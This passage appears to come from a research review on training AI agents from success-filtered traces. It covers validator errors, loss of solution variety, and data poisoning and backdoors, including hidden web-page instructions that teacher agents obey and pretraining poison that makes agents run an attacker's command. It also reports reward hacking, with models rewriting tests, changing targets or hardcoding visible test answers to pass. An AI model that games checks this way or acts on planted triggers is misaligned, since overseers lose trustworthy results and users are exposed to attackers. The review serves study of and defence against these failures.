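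This is a toy model, and Bu and colleagues warn against applying its results directly to large language models. But they cite experiments on real models in which reinforcement learning made reasoning less varied and sometimes lost correct solutions that the original model could find. Evidence from coding agents is harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 491 successful traces from stronger teachers, and it solved 15.3% of a benchmark's tasks. When they added 868 of that model's own successes and trained again from the original model, the score fell to 8.7%. With a more restrictive agent program, a smaller model improved from 7% to 9% to 10% over two rounds of training on its own successes, and further gains were negligible. Lost variety could explain both results, but Pan and colleagues did not measure it. Weak traces could also explain the first result, and the slow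 learning that Russo's formula predicts could explain the second. Xue and colleagues' desktop agents, by contrast, kept improving over three rounds.

Work on *model collapse* gives another reason to expect narrowing. Model collapse is the decline of models trained, generation after generation, on their own output or that of earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that in both text and images, common patterns grow, rare ones fade and the output becomes less varied. In the simplest theoretical case, each generation learns only from samples of the last one, and eventually a single outcome remains. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its share at the start. Outcomes can therefore disappear by chance even when they are no worse than the others, much as surnames die out in an isolated village.

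A validator can't fully prevent this, because it happens without errors. Checking removes wrong traces, which should stop a model from drifting towards wrong answers, but it doesn't restore a correct solution that was missing from the last batch. Even with a perfect validator, a model can end up with only one correct way of doing each task.

The best-supported countermeasure in Xie and Hu's review is to keep enough real data in every generation instead of replacing it with synthetic data. Xue and colleagues similarly mix their agents' successful traces with general-purpose data so that the model doesn't forget other skills. Losing variety in the model's solutions matters when a new task needs the approach that disappeared, or when a developer relies on many different attempts to solve a hard problem. A defender of success filters can point out that it doesn't matter to someone who needs only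 one working patch.

### Missing recovery

When a student makes a mistake, it enters a situation that its training data may not cover. Suppose a teacher makes a serious mistake in 40 of 100 attempts, recovers in ten of them and succeeds in the other 60. The filter keeps 70 traces. Only ten of these (14%) contain a serious mistake, compared with 40% of all attempts. The recovery works in all ten, so the student sees no example of a repair that made things worse. A weaker student will probably make more mistakes than its teacher, and the filter leaves it fewer examples of what to do next.

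Other common rules remove more recoveries. Traces with a mistake and a repair are usually longer than those without. When Pan and colleagues limited each task to two traces, they preferred those with the fewest rounds. One of the training sets in *From Patches to Trajectories* keeps only the shortest successful trace for each task. *SWE-Master*'s filter removes traces with malformed commands and those with more than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens, which make up about 5% of the successes. Each rule saves memory or makes the examples cleaner, but a student also needs examples of what a competent agent does after a malformed command.

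Lan and colleagues give a direct example from WebShop, where the task was to buy a black wall lamp for under $100. GPT-3 opened a table lamp's page by mistake, noticed the error and went back to the search. The student could complete this task from the beginning, but it failed when the researchers started it on the wrong lamp's page, because it did not go back to the search. The researchers also saw students buy an unsuitable product from the first page of results when they should have looked at the next page.

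Successful traces do teach some of this. Weaker agents often get stuck repeating one action, and Pan and colleagues counted how often a model did the same thing three times in a row. After training on their 491 successes, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, still got stuck this way in 31% of attempts on one benchmark, down from 47%, and in 21% on another, down from about 40%. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved on one benchmark and became slightly worse on the other.

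Developers can respond to this objection by collecting recoveries on purpose, as Lu and colleagues did when an operator rescued their robot. In software, they can start attempts from a state where something has already gone wrong. Lan and colleagues used failed teacher traces to find such states, which is one of several ways to reuse failures. Their student succeeded on 62% of WebShop tasks, compared with 53.6% for training on successes alone. Some of that gain may have come from tasks the student had never solved before, so it does not measure the value of recovery alone. Reinforcement learning also fills some of the gap without special effort, because the model keeps making new attempts, some of which include its latest mistakes.

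## The case for judging data by its origin

The biases described so far are accidental, but an attacker can find out or guess what the filter accepts and supply only data that passes. Security researchers conclude that good results on ordinary tests can't prove that a training set is safe, and that developers also need to know who could have changed the data.

If an accidental fault affects 1% of inputs, 300 random tests will miss it only about 5% of the time. But if an attacker plants misbehaviour that depends on a cue found in one ordinary input in ten million, a million random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. The attacker chooses the cue, so it may never appear by accident.

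*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays a contractor to train a neural network. The customer keeps some examples private and accepts the network only if its accuracy on them reaches a target. A dishonest contractor tries to reach the target while also making the network misbehave on inputs with some secret property. An honest contractor also aims for the target, so the customer learns little about the contractor's honesty from seeing the network reach it.

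### What a backdoored model is

An agent's policy, π, turns an observation o (whatever the agent sees at one step) into probabilities for its possible actions. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define a backdoored policy as two policies in one:

π(o) = π_attack(o) if o contains the trigger

π(o) = π_normal(o) otherwise

The attacker wants the first policy to produce the chosen behaviour reliably and the second to do the user's work as well as a clean model would. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) allows the trigger to be any condition on the user's input, the agent's surroundings, its memory or the software that runs it, not just a particular string of text. Two or three ordinary technical terms appearing together could be enough, and there are too many such combinations to try them all.

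The definition also gives the effect of a backdoor on a benchmark score. Let q be the share of test tasks that contain the trigger. Then

measured pass rate = (1 − q) × pass rate without the trigger + q × pass rate with it

If q is zero, the measured pass rate is that of the normal policy. Even if q is above zero, the pass rate falls only when the attacker's behaviour makes the task fail.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists several measures researchers use to assess an attack: its success rate, the model's performance on clean inputs, the amount of poisoned data needed, and how well the backdoor survives further training. The review singles out "clean label" attacks, in which a human checker would agree that every poisoned example is correctly labelled. Checking labels more carefully does not remove these examples.

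Testing also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm can plant a backdoor so that small changes to an application guarantee approval. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the firm's secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. For some simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data.

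These proofs assume that the attacker controls the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data alone would usually leave patterns that existing statistical methods can detect. The proofs therefore give more reason to distrust a downloaded model than a downloaded dataset.

### Where an attacker can get in

Developers build a language model in stages. *Pretraining* teaches it to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. *Post-training*, which includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then turns it into an assistant or an agent. An attacker needs something different to poison the data at each stage.

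| Point of entry | What the attacker must control | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Pages that end up in the pretraining data | Anyone who can publish online |
| Purchased or shared datasets | A small share of the examples | A supplier, contractor or volunteer contributor |
| Human feedback | Some of the judgments used to train a reward model | A person who rates answers |
| Downloaded base models | The weights, before the developer receives them | Whoever trained or uploaded the model |
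| Environments where traces are collected | A web page or tool output that the teacher reads | The owner of the website or tool |

The last of these is particular to agents. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, the teacher model obeys them while working on an ordinary task, and the developer records the trace. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. The attacker never touches the dataset but does need some knowledge of the developer's system, because an action in the wrong format would only teach the student a command that doesn't work. The teacher also has to visit the page, and the trace has to pass any filter the developer applies.

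*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more routes. Some companies let customers upload data to fine-tune a model that the customers can't inspect. Users also share adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, and a person who downloads one knows little about how it was made.

### From digit readers to web-scale data

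Early attacks on machine learning did visible damage. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack on a simple classifier trained on 100 examples to tell two handwritten digits apart. One crafted example raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, which a developer would notice when testing the classifier. The attacker knew the learning method and all the training data, which the paper presents as a worst case.

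Five years later, Gu and colleagues produced attacks that such a test would miss. Their backdoored digit-recognition network had an error rate on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, yet it misread more than 99% of images carrying the attacker's mark as the attacker intended. A similar network for American road signs misidentified over 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker as speed limit signs.

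They then retrained part of a backdoored road-sign network on clean Swedish signs, as a user might after downloading it. Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of marked ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that had never been backdoored.

Many researchers had already shown what poisoned data could do, usually by assuming that the attacker had got it into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could get it there. Maintainers often publish large image datasets as lists of web addresses, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, anyone can buy the name and serve different images from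 the same addresses.

Someone who spent $60 a year on lapsed domains could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. With $1,000, the same buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets. Researchers bought some lapsed domains, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

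A second method exploited the timing of the periodic Wikipedia snapshots that many training sets use. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but anyone could predict roughly when a snapshot would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot after editors had removed it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate doesn't account for the bans and limits that would probably stop anyone who tried it at that scale.

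The fixes were partial. Six of the ten datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash for every image, a short code that changes whenever the file does, so that users can discard altered files. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still came without hashes. Hash checks also reject harmless changes, because websites often resize and re-encode their images. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million available images. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding back each snapshot while editors correct it. A one-day delay would catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

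### 250 documents

Until recently, most work on poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set and repeated every combination three times.

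The planted behaviour was deliberately harmless. The model was meant to produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each token is. A rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

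Souly and colleagues then resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to test a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

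Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In the curve they fitted to these results, a hundredfold increase in data raises that number by only three or four, although they warn that other formulas might fit as well. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch languages. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

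The order of the examples and later training made more difference. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the attack success rate of GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and longer training almost eliminated the behaviour in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't target it as precisely.

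Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models, or for harder goals such as making a model write insecure code.

### Why a fixed number changes the problem

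If 250 poisoned documents are enough for both the smallest and the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study, an attacker's work stays the same as the training set grows, and a larger training set draws on more places where the attacker could leave those documents. If the attacker instead needed 0.1% of the training text, larger models would be harder to poison. At the average length of the study's poisoned documents, 0.1% comes to about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

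The defender's work gets harder. Suppose the largest training set consists of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Someone who read 100,000 of them at random would have only a 9% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. A screening program that catches 99% of poison would force an attacker to plant about 25,000 documents for 250 to get through. But a program that catches 90% would raise the number to only 2,500, which one person with a language model could write. Advocates of provenance therefore want to limit who can contribute data, as well as screen what arrives.

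Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting chosen text into a particular company's training set, not the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make that page longer. Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, since the attacker has to commit to the poisoned data first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

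### How realistic the threat is

Sceptics can point out that researchers staged nearly all of these attacks on their own models. A real attacker doesn't know how a developer selects and cleans its data, or what training comes afterwards. Results also carry over poorly from one model to another. Li and colleagues ran a range of published attacks under the same conditions and found that some weight-editing attacks that had worked on older models had much less effect on newer ones. Backdoors that crossed from one language to another almost perfectly in large models failed entirely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

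The objection about later training is now somewhat weaker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, aiming to make the eventual agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They then turned their models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The post-training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with GRPO on tasks that a program could check.

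With poison making up 0.1% of the text, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request. The figure was 10.5% for a rare trigger that the attacker had to plant in something the agent would read. Reinforcement learning on validated tasks made the agents better at their work but did not remove the backdoor with the natural trigger. The model ran the command on 91.3% of those prompts before reinforcement learning and 92.7% after.

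Ability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. In ordinary command-line tasks without the trigger, the agents never ran the attacker's command. Larger models were also more vulnerable. With the naturally occurring trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

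The figure of 250 documents does not apply to this result. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their training text, roughly half a million documents. When they cut that to 2,500, using the rare trigger, the command appeared for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So a few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour in a model before post-training, and a very large number can plant a dangerous one that lasts, but nobody in either study reliably planted a dangerous, lasting backdoor with a few hundred.

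Judging data by its origin also has limits. Li and colleagues found that entirely benign examples can weaken a model's safety training, so even honest suppliers can do damage. A signed record of a dataset's history can also be accurate when the data is poisoned. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, concludes that such records make a system more transparent but don't establish that it behaves safely. They are mainly useful for identifying who had the opportunity to interfere and which data to remove if someone did.

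There is much less evidence that attacks have happened than that they are possible. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, they knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset, although criminals already bought lapsed domains for other purposes, such as spreading malware. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In the first, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In the second, LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious.

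That search covered one method of attack on images, and for LAION-400M it ended in August 2022. We can't use it to count incidents up to December 2026, especially for text or agent traces. Hu and colleagues cite a July 2026 study by Graf and others, which found that planted text can get through realistic systems for collecting web data, but that was also a demonstration. Even a short list of confirmed attacks would be weak reassurance, because successful backdoors are hard to notice.

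## How often validators are wrong, and what models learn from the errors

Validator errors can let bad examples into a training set even without an attacker. SWE-Gym, the collection behind the moto and pandas examples, accepted a task if the maintainers' own fix passed the hidden tests and the original code failed them. This check proves that the tests accept at least one solution, but they may still reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones.

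### How the SWE-Gym audit worked

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues audited the 2,265 usable tasks in the collection with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. For every check in the tests that fail before a fix and must pass after it, both models judged whether a programmer who had only the issue and the code could know what the check required. Neither model saw how often anyone had solved a task, so a task's difficulty couldn't affect their judgments.

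When either model flagged a check, an agent wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the issue but differs from the maintainers' fix in the detail in question, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected the witness and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. For 374 tasks, mostly ones on which the models disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's witness and the two debated. The debates cleared 171 of these tasks.

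A passing patch counted as wrong only if both models labelled it wrong and a script, like the one in the pandas example, showed that it broke something that used to work. This rule misses patches that break nothing but fix only part of the bug.

Running code can prove that a test rejects a patch, but someone still has to decide whether the patch was reasonable. For example, one issue reports a fault with a certain kind of array and traces it to a function, whose behaviour it illustrates with a plain integer. The hidden test checks both an integer and an array. One model judged that the integer check went beyond the issue, while the other judged that a fix which left integers broken hadn't dealt with the cause.

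Two of the researchers therefore labelled a random sample without seeing the verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 flagged checks required something that the issue and the code did not specify. One researcher said the same of three of the 30 unflagged checks, and the other said it of one. Of 15 supposedly wrong patches, one researcher judged 10 to be wrong and the other judged 12. The error rates reported by the audit may be somewhat too high, but the researchers' labels support most of its verdicts.

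### Correct fixes that fail

Of the 2,001 tasks whose checks the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. In about half the faulty tasks, a test required behaviour that was not requested in the issue. For instance, one moto issue is a request for one function to return long lists of results in pages, but the hidden test also requires this of a second function that the issue never mentions.

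The faults were most common in tasks that models failed to solve. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of 512 sampled tasks, in their original form, eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. These figures rise to 83% and 28% when they include faults that the researchers could repair by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Human annotators from another project had labelled most of the tasks the sample came from, and their labels showed a similar contrast, with 61% and 21%.

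If the verdicts were right, repairing the tasks by stating the missing requirement should help the model, and it did. On 154 repaired tasks, the model passed an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its average stayed the same on 92 unchanged tasks that the researchers measured again.

Faulty tests account for part of the apparent shortage of hard tasks in a success-only training set. Making more attempts at unsolved tasks helps if they are hard, but many of them require the model to guess a detail they don't state. When the researchers gave the model 16 more attempts and a larger budget, 79% of the tasks that stayed unsolved had a faulty test, compared with 34% of those it solved at least once. Dropping every unsolved task therefore removes mostly faulty tasks, but also the minority that are sound and hard.

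### Wrong patches that pass

On a set of 512 tasks that remained after the audit, the model produced 1,854 distinct passing patches. The researchers confirmed that 26.1% of them were wrong and could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct. Claude alone classified 38% of the patches as wrong, and GPT alone classified 59% as wrong. The true share of wrong patches could be well above a quarter, though the human labellers doubted some of the confirmed cases, which suggests it could be lower.

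At every level of difficulty, between 19% and 36% of the passing patches were wrong, so keeping only tasks of medium difficulty, as many developers do, would not remove the wrong patches. More than half of the tasks with a passing patch had at least one that was wrong.

### Right results, doubtful methods

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined how eight models reached passing results on 47 coding tasks, using 1,136 passing traces. For each task, they merged several passing traces into a map of known ways to solve it. They scored the other traces by how much of the map each covered and by whether the model explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. The 122 traces that scored below a fixed threshold, 10.7% of the total, counted as "lucky passes". The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

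Most lucky passes aren't false positives. Sahoo and colleagues sorted the 122 traces into five types and attributed only one, incomplete fixes, to gaps in the tests. That type accounts for 41 traces, or 3.6% of all passes. In another 42, the model reached its patch by repeated trial and error, and in 15 it took an unusual but valid route. The 3.6% can't be compared directly with the 26.1% from SWE-Gym, because Sahoo and colleagues inferred incomplete work from the steps in a trace, while the SWE-Gym audit ran code to expose errors.

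In mathematics, the equivalent of a lucky pass is a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the open model Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning behind three models' correct answers, and it found flaws in 20–40% of them. The figure depends on the judge. Many of the judges they tried were too strict and flagged, for example, unsimplified fractions.

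When Ding and colleagues trained a mathematics model with ordinary reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct answers that were flawed stayed near 30%. Treating flawed answers as failures slowed the model's improvement at first but later led to higher scores on a mathematics contest. They conclude that flawed answers help a weak model, which can rarely produce sound ones, but hold back a stronger model.

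Their method turns this into a reward of 1 for a sound correct answer, 0 for a flawed correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Training compares each reward with the group's average. While wrong answers outnumber sound ones, the average is below zero, so training encourages flawed correct answers. Once sound answers outnumber wrong ones, the average rises above zero and training automatically starts to discourage flawed correct answers.

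Those experiments used reinforcement learning. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to how success-filtered data is used. They fine-tuned a model that answers questions about images on 50,000 examples, of which 0, 10, 20 or 30% had the right answer but faulty reasoning. Raising the faulty share from 0 to 30% lowered the score on one visual mathematics benchmark from 63.1% to 61.3% and on another from 78.6% to 77.0%, but barely changed the score on a test of reading fine detail in images. Even with 30% faulty examples, the model did better on all five benchmarks than it had before fine-tuning.

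These losses are small and may be partly due to chance. They suggest that scattered bad reasoning reduces the share of useful training examples more than it teaches the model to reason badly. Benchmark scores may not reveal harmful habits, so it remains an open question whether a model can learn them from examples with truly correct outcomes.

### Which errors reach the model

A validator's mistake affects a model only if it changes the training signal, and in GRPO a group of attempts at a task gives no signal if they all fail. In the original SWE-Gym sample, never-solved tasks with faulty tests supplied 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups with a signal. Sometimes-solved tasks with faulty tests supplied 16.6% of all groups and 19.5% of those with a signal.

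A filter that drops never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the faulty tasks in the sample but only 4% of the training signal that comes from faulty tasks, so the first figure overstates how useful the filter is. The rest of that signal comes from tasks where the tests accept some correct fixes and reject others.

In one such task, the model had to resolve a pandas issue by adding a warning that a feature would be removed. The issue didn't give the wording, but the hidden test required the maintainers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, and four failed only because their wording differed. The model may have memorized the sentence from a later version of pandas in its pretraining data. If so, the test rewarded memorization rather than skill at fixing the code.

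A success filter would keep the two good traces that passed in this group and discard the four correct fixes that failed on wording. The student would lose four good examples, whereas GRPO would make those fixes less likely. This is an advantage of training only on successes, because a false negative removes data but never teaches the student to avoid a correct answer.

Filtering for successes is safer than GRPO when tests are too strict, but it can be riskier when they are too loose and produce false positives. If all eight attempts pass and two of them are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group under GRPO. A success filter keeps all eight traces, so the student learns to imitate the two wrong ones as readily as the others.

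### Training on audited tasks

To find out whether correcting the tests helps, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The first set was the original sample. The audited set matched it in difficulty, but the researchers had removed, repaired or replaced the faulty tasks. The filtered set was the original sample with each never-solved task replaced by one that the model sometimes solved. The last set added new tests to the audited tasks to catch wrong patches. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on two benchmarks whose projects didn't appear in training.

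| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original sample | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original sample, never-solved tasks exchanged | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with new tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points more than training on the original sample. Individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when the two were averaged, all three audited runs gained more than any of the three original runs. The pass-rate filter gave no such benefit. Its tasks produced the largest share of groups with a training signal, but a fifth of that signal still came from tasks with faulty tests.

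The difference appeared late in training. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the models trained on the original sample peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while those trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from removing misleading rewards or from replacing impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones.

The 493 new tests came from the scripts that had exposed wrong patches. They covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. On those 143 tasks, the training reward dropped by about 13 points. It dropped by about as much when the researchers applied the new tests to patches from models that had trained without them, so the drop doesn't show that the model was adapting to a stricter standard. In the two runs they compared, training with the new tests made a model only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage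 points more likely to pass them.

The new tests also made no detectable difference on the benchmarks. This doesn't show false positives are harmless, because three quarters of them still earned a reward. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer of them might not score higher. *Arctic-SWE* did report a gain from stronger tests, in single runs on 4,889 tasks whose tests were known to be loose.

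### When one trace in a hundred cheats

The wrong patches in SWE-Gym appear to be mostly honest mistakes. Deliberate cheating is rarer, but a small amount of it can matter much more. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could count cheats exactly. A model must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate program, not used in training, checks each answer against the original problem.

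The teacher model was OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. A success filter kept 15,599 of its traces, of which about 1.2%, roughly 190, were unprompted cheats.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models with reinforcement learning, without any of these traces. Two learned to cheat, and the other six became better at the arithmetic. The researchers then fine-tuned the six on the filtered traces before the same reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, all six still almost never cheated, so a developer who tested them at that point would have seen little wrong. During reinforcement learning, cheating rose sharply within about 100 steps in the most susceptible models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in over 96% of their attempts in the final evaluation. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated.

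To check that the cheats were responsible, the researchers removed them from the traces and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems properly, the best result of any remedy they tried. The examples also seem to have shaped how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when trained on traces that included cheats, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat by itself, changed the target.

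In a further experiment, 5%, 10% or 20% of a fixed set of 2,000 training traces were cheats. All three small models tested began cheating earlier when the share of cheats was higher. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate reached about 80% with every mixture. The other two models levelled off at about 19% and 40% when 5% of the traces were cheats, and reached 45–52% when 10% or 20% were.

Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But in a training set of fixed size, the number and the share rise together, so this experiment can't separate their effects. Comparing Khalifa and colleagues' two experiments gives better evidence. Llama-3.2-3B cheated in under 20% of attempts after training on about 190 cheats among 15,599 traces, but in about 80% after training on only 100 among 2,000. This suggests that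 the share matters, although the two experiments also differed in how much good data the model saw.

The cheating spread to other coding tasks. The researchers gave three of the models problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Another model then looked for solutions that merely returned the answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that did this rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. None of the models had practised this trick in the arithmetic task, so they had apparently learned something more general than how to edit a test file.

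### Delay, plateau or collapse

Real validators make the same mistake every time they check the same kind of answer, and a model can learn to exploit that. Earlier work on faulty validators mostly assumed random mistakes, which tend to average out.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and built different faults into the validator. With a perfect validator, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors and most systematic false negatives delayed this progress but did not change the final accuracy. In an extreme case, the validator rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, the other learned to repeat English words in a way that evaded the language detector, and both then continued to improve.

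False positives did lasting damage. When the validator accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it was soon accepting almost everything, and progress stopped because all attempts earned the same reward. The models did even worse when the validator accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, although this version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

In another version, the validator accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, so their accuracy levelled off below what it could have reached. When it was "python", they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output, and their accuracy fell to almost zero.

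Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

conditional advantage = average advantage, under a perfect validator, of the attempts that show the behaviour

A behaviour's value is positive if attempts that show it are correct more often than those that don't, and negative if less often. Frequent behaviours with a positive value tended to cause a plateau, and frequent ones with a negative value caused a collapse. Rare behaviours could spread alongside correct answers if their value was positive, but usually died out if it was negative.

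Using a perfect validator for one step in ten rescued most of the runs that would have levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. In both cases, the models usually kept the bad behaviour and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both validators.

### A leaky test suite that did little damage

Egashira and colleagues designed the faults they studied, so their experiments show what can happen more than what usually happens. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used tests that people really train on, taken from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project added roughly a hundred generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests and another with the extra tests, kept everything else the same, and committed to the main analysis in advance.

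After 400 steps, the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 percentage points ahead on exercises they hadn't seen. Given the uncertainty, the lead could have been as large as 0.75 points, still well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set beforehand as the limit for a minor effect. Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that failed the extra ones was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Only about half of the programs that failed the extra tests were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code.

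The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two other families of small models gave similar results. The share of false positives stayed flat in one and fell slightly in the other. Runs of 800 steps also showed no growth in that share, though only one of the two families tested gave results precise enough to rule out a modest rise.

The errors seem to predate the training. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before it, and sampling 16 solutions per exercise at that stage was enough to predict which exercises would produce false positives. When a group contained both a false and a true pass, both earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the false one. In 12–14% of the groups with any pass, every pass was false and GRPO reinforced only wrong programs, but the share of wrong programs still didn't grow.

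The loose tests did make training scores misleading. Models trained with the loose tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained with the extra tests, but did no better on new exercises.

### Why the results differ

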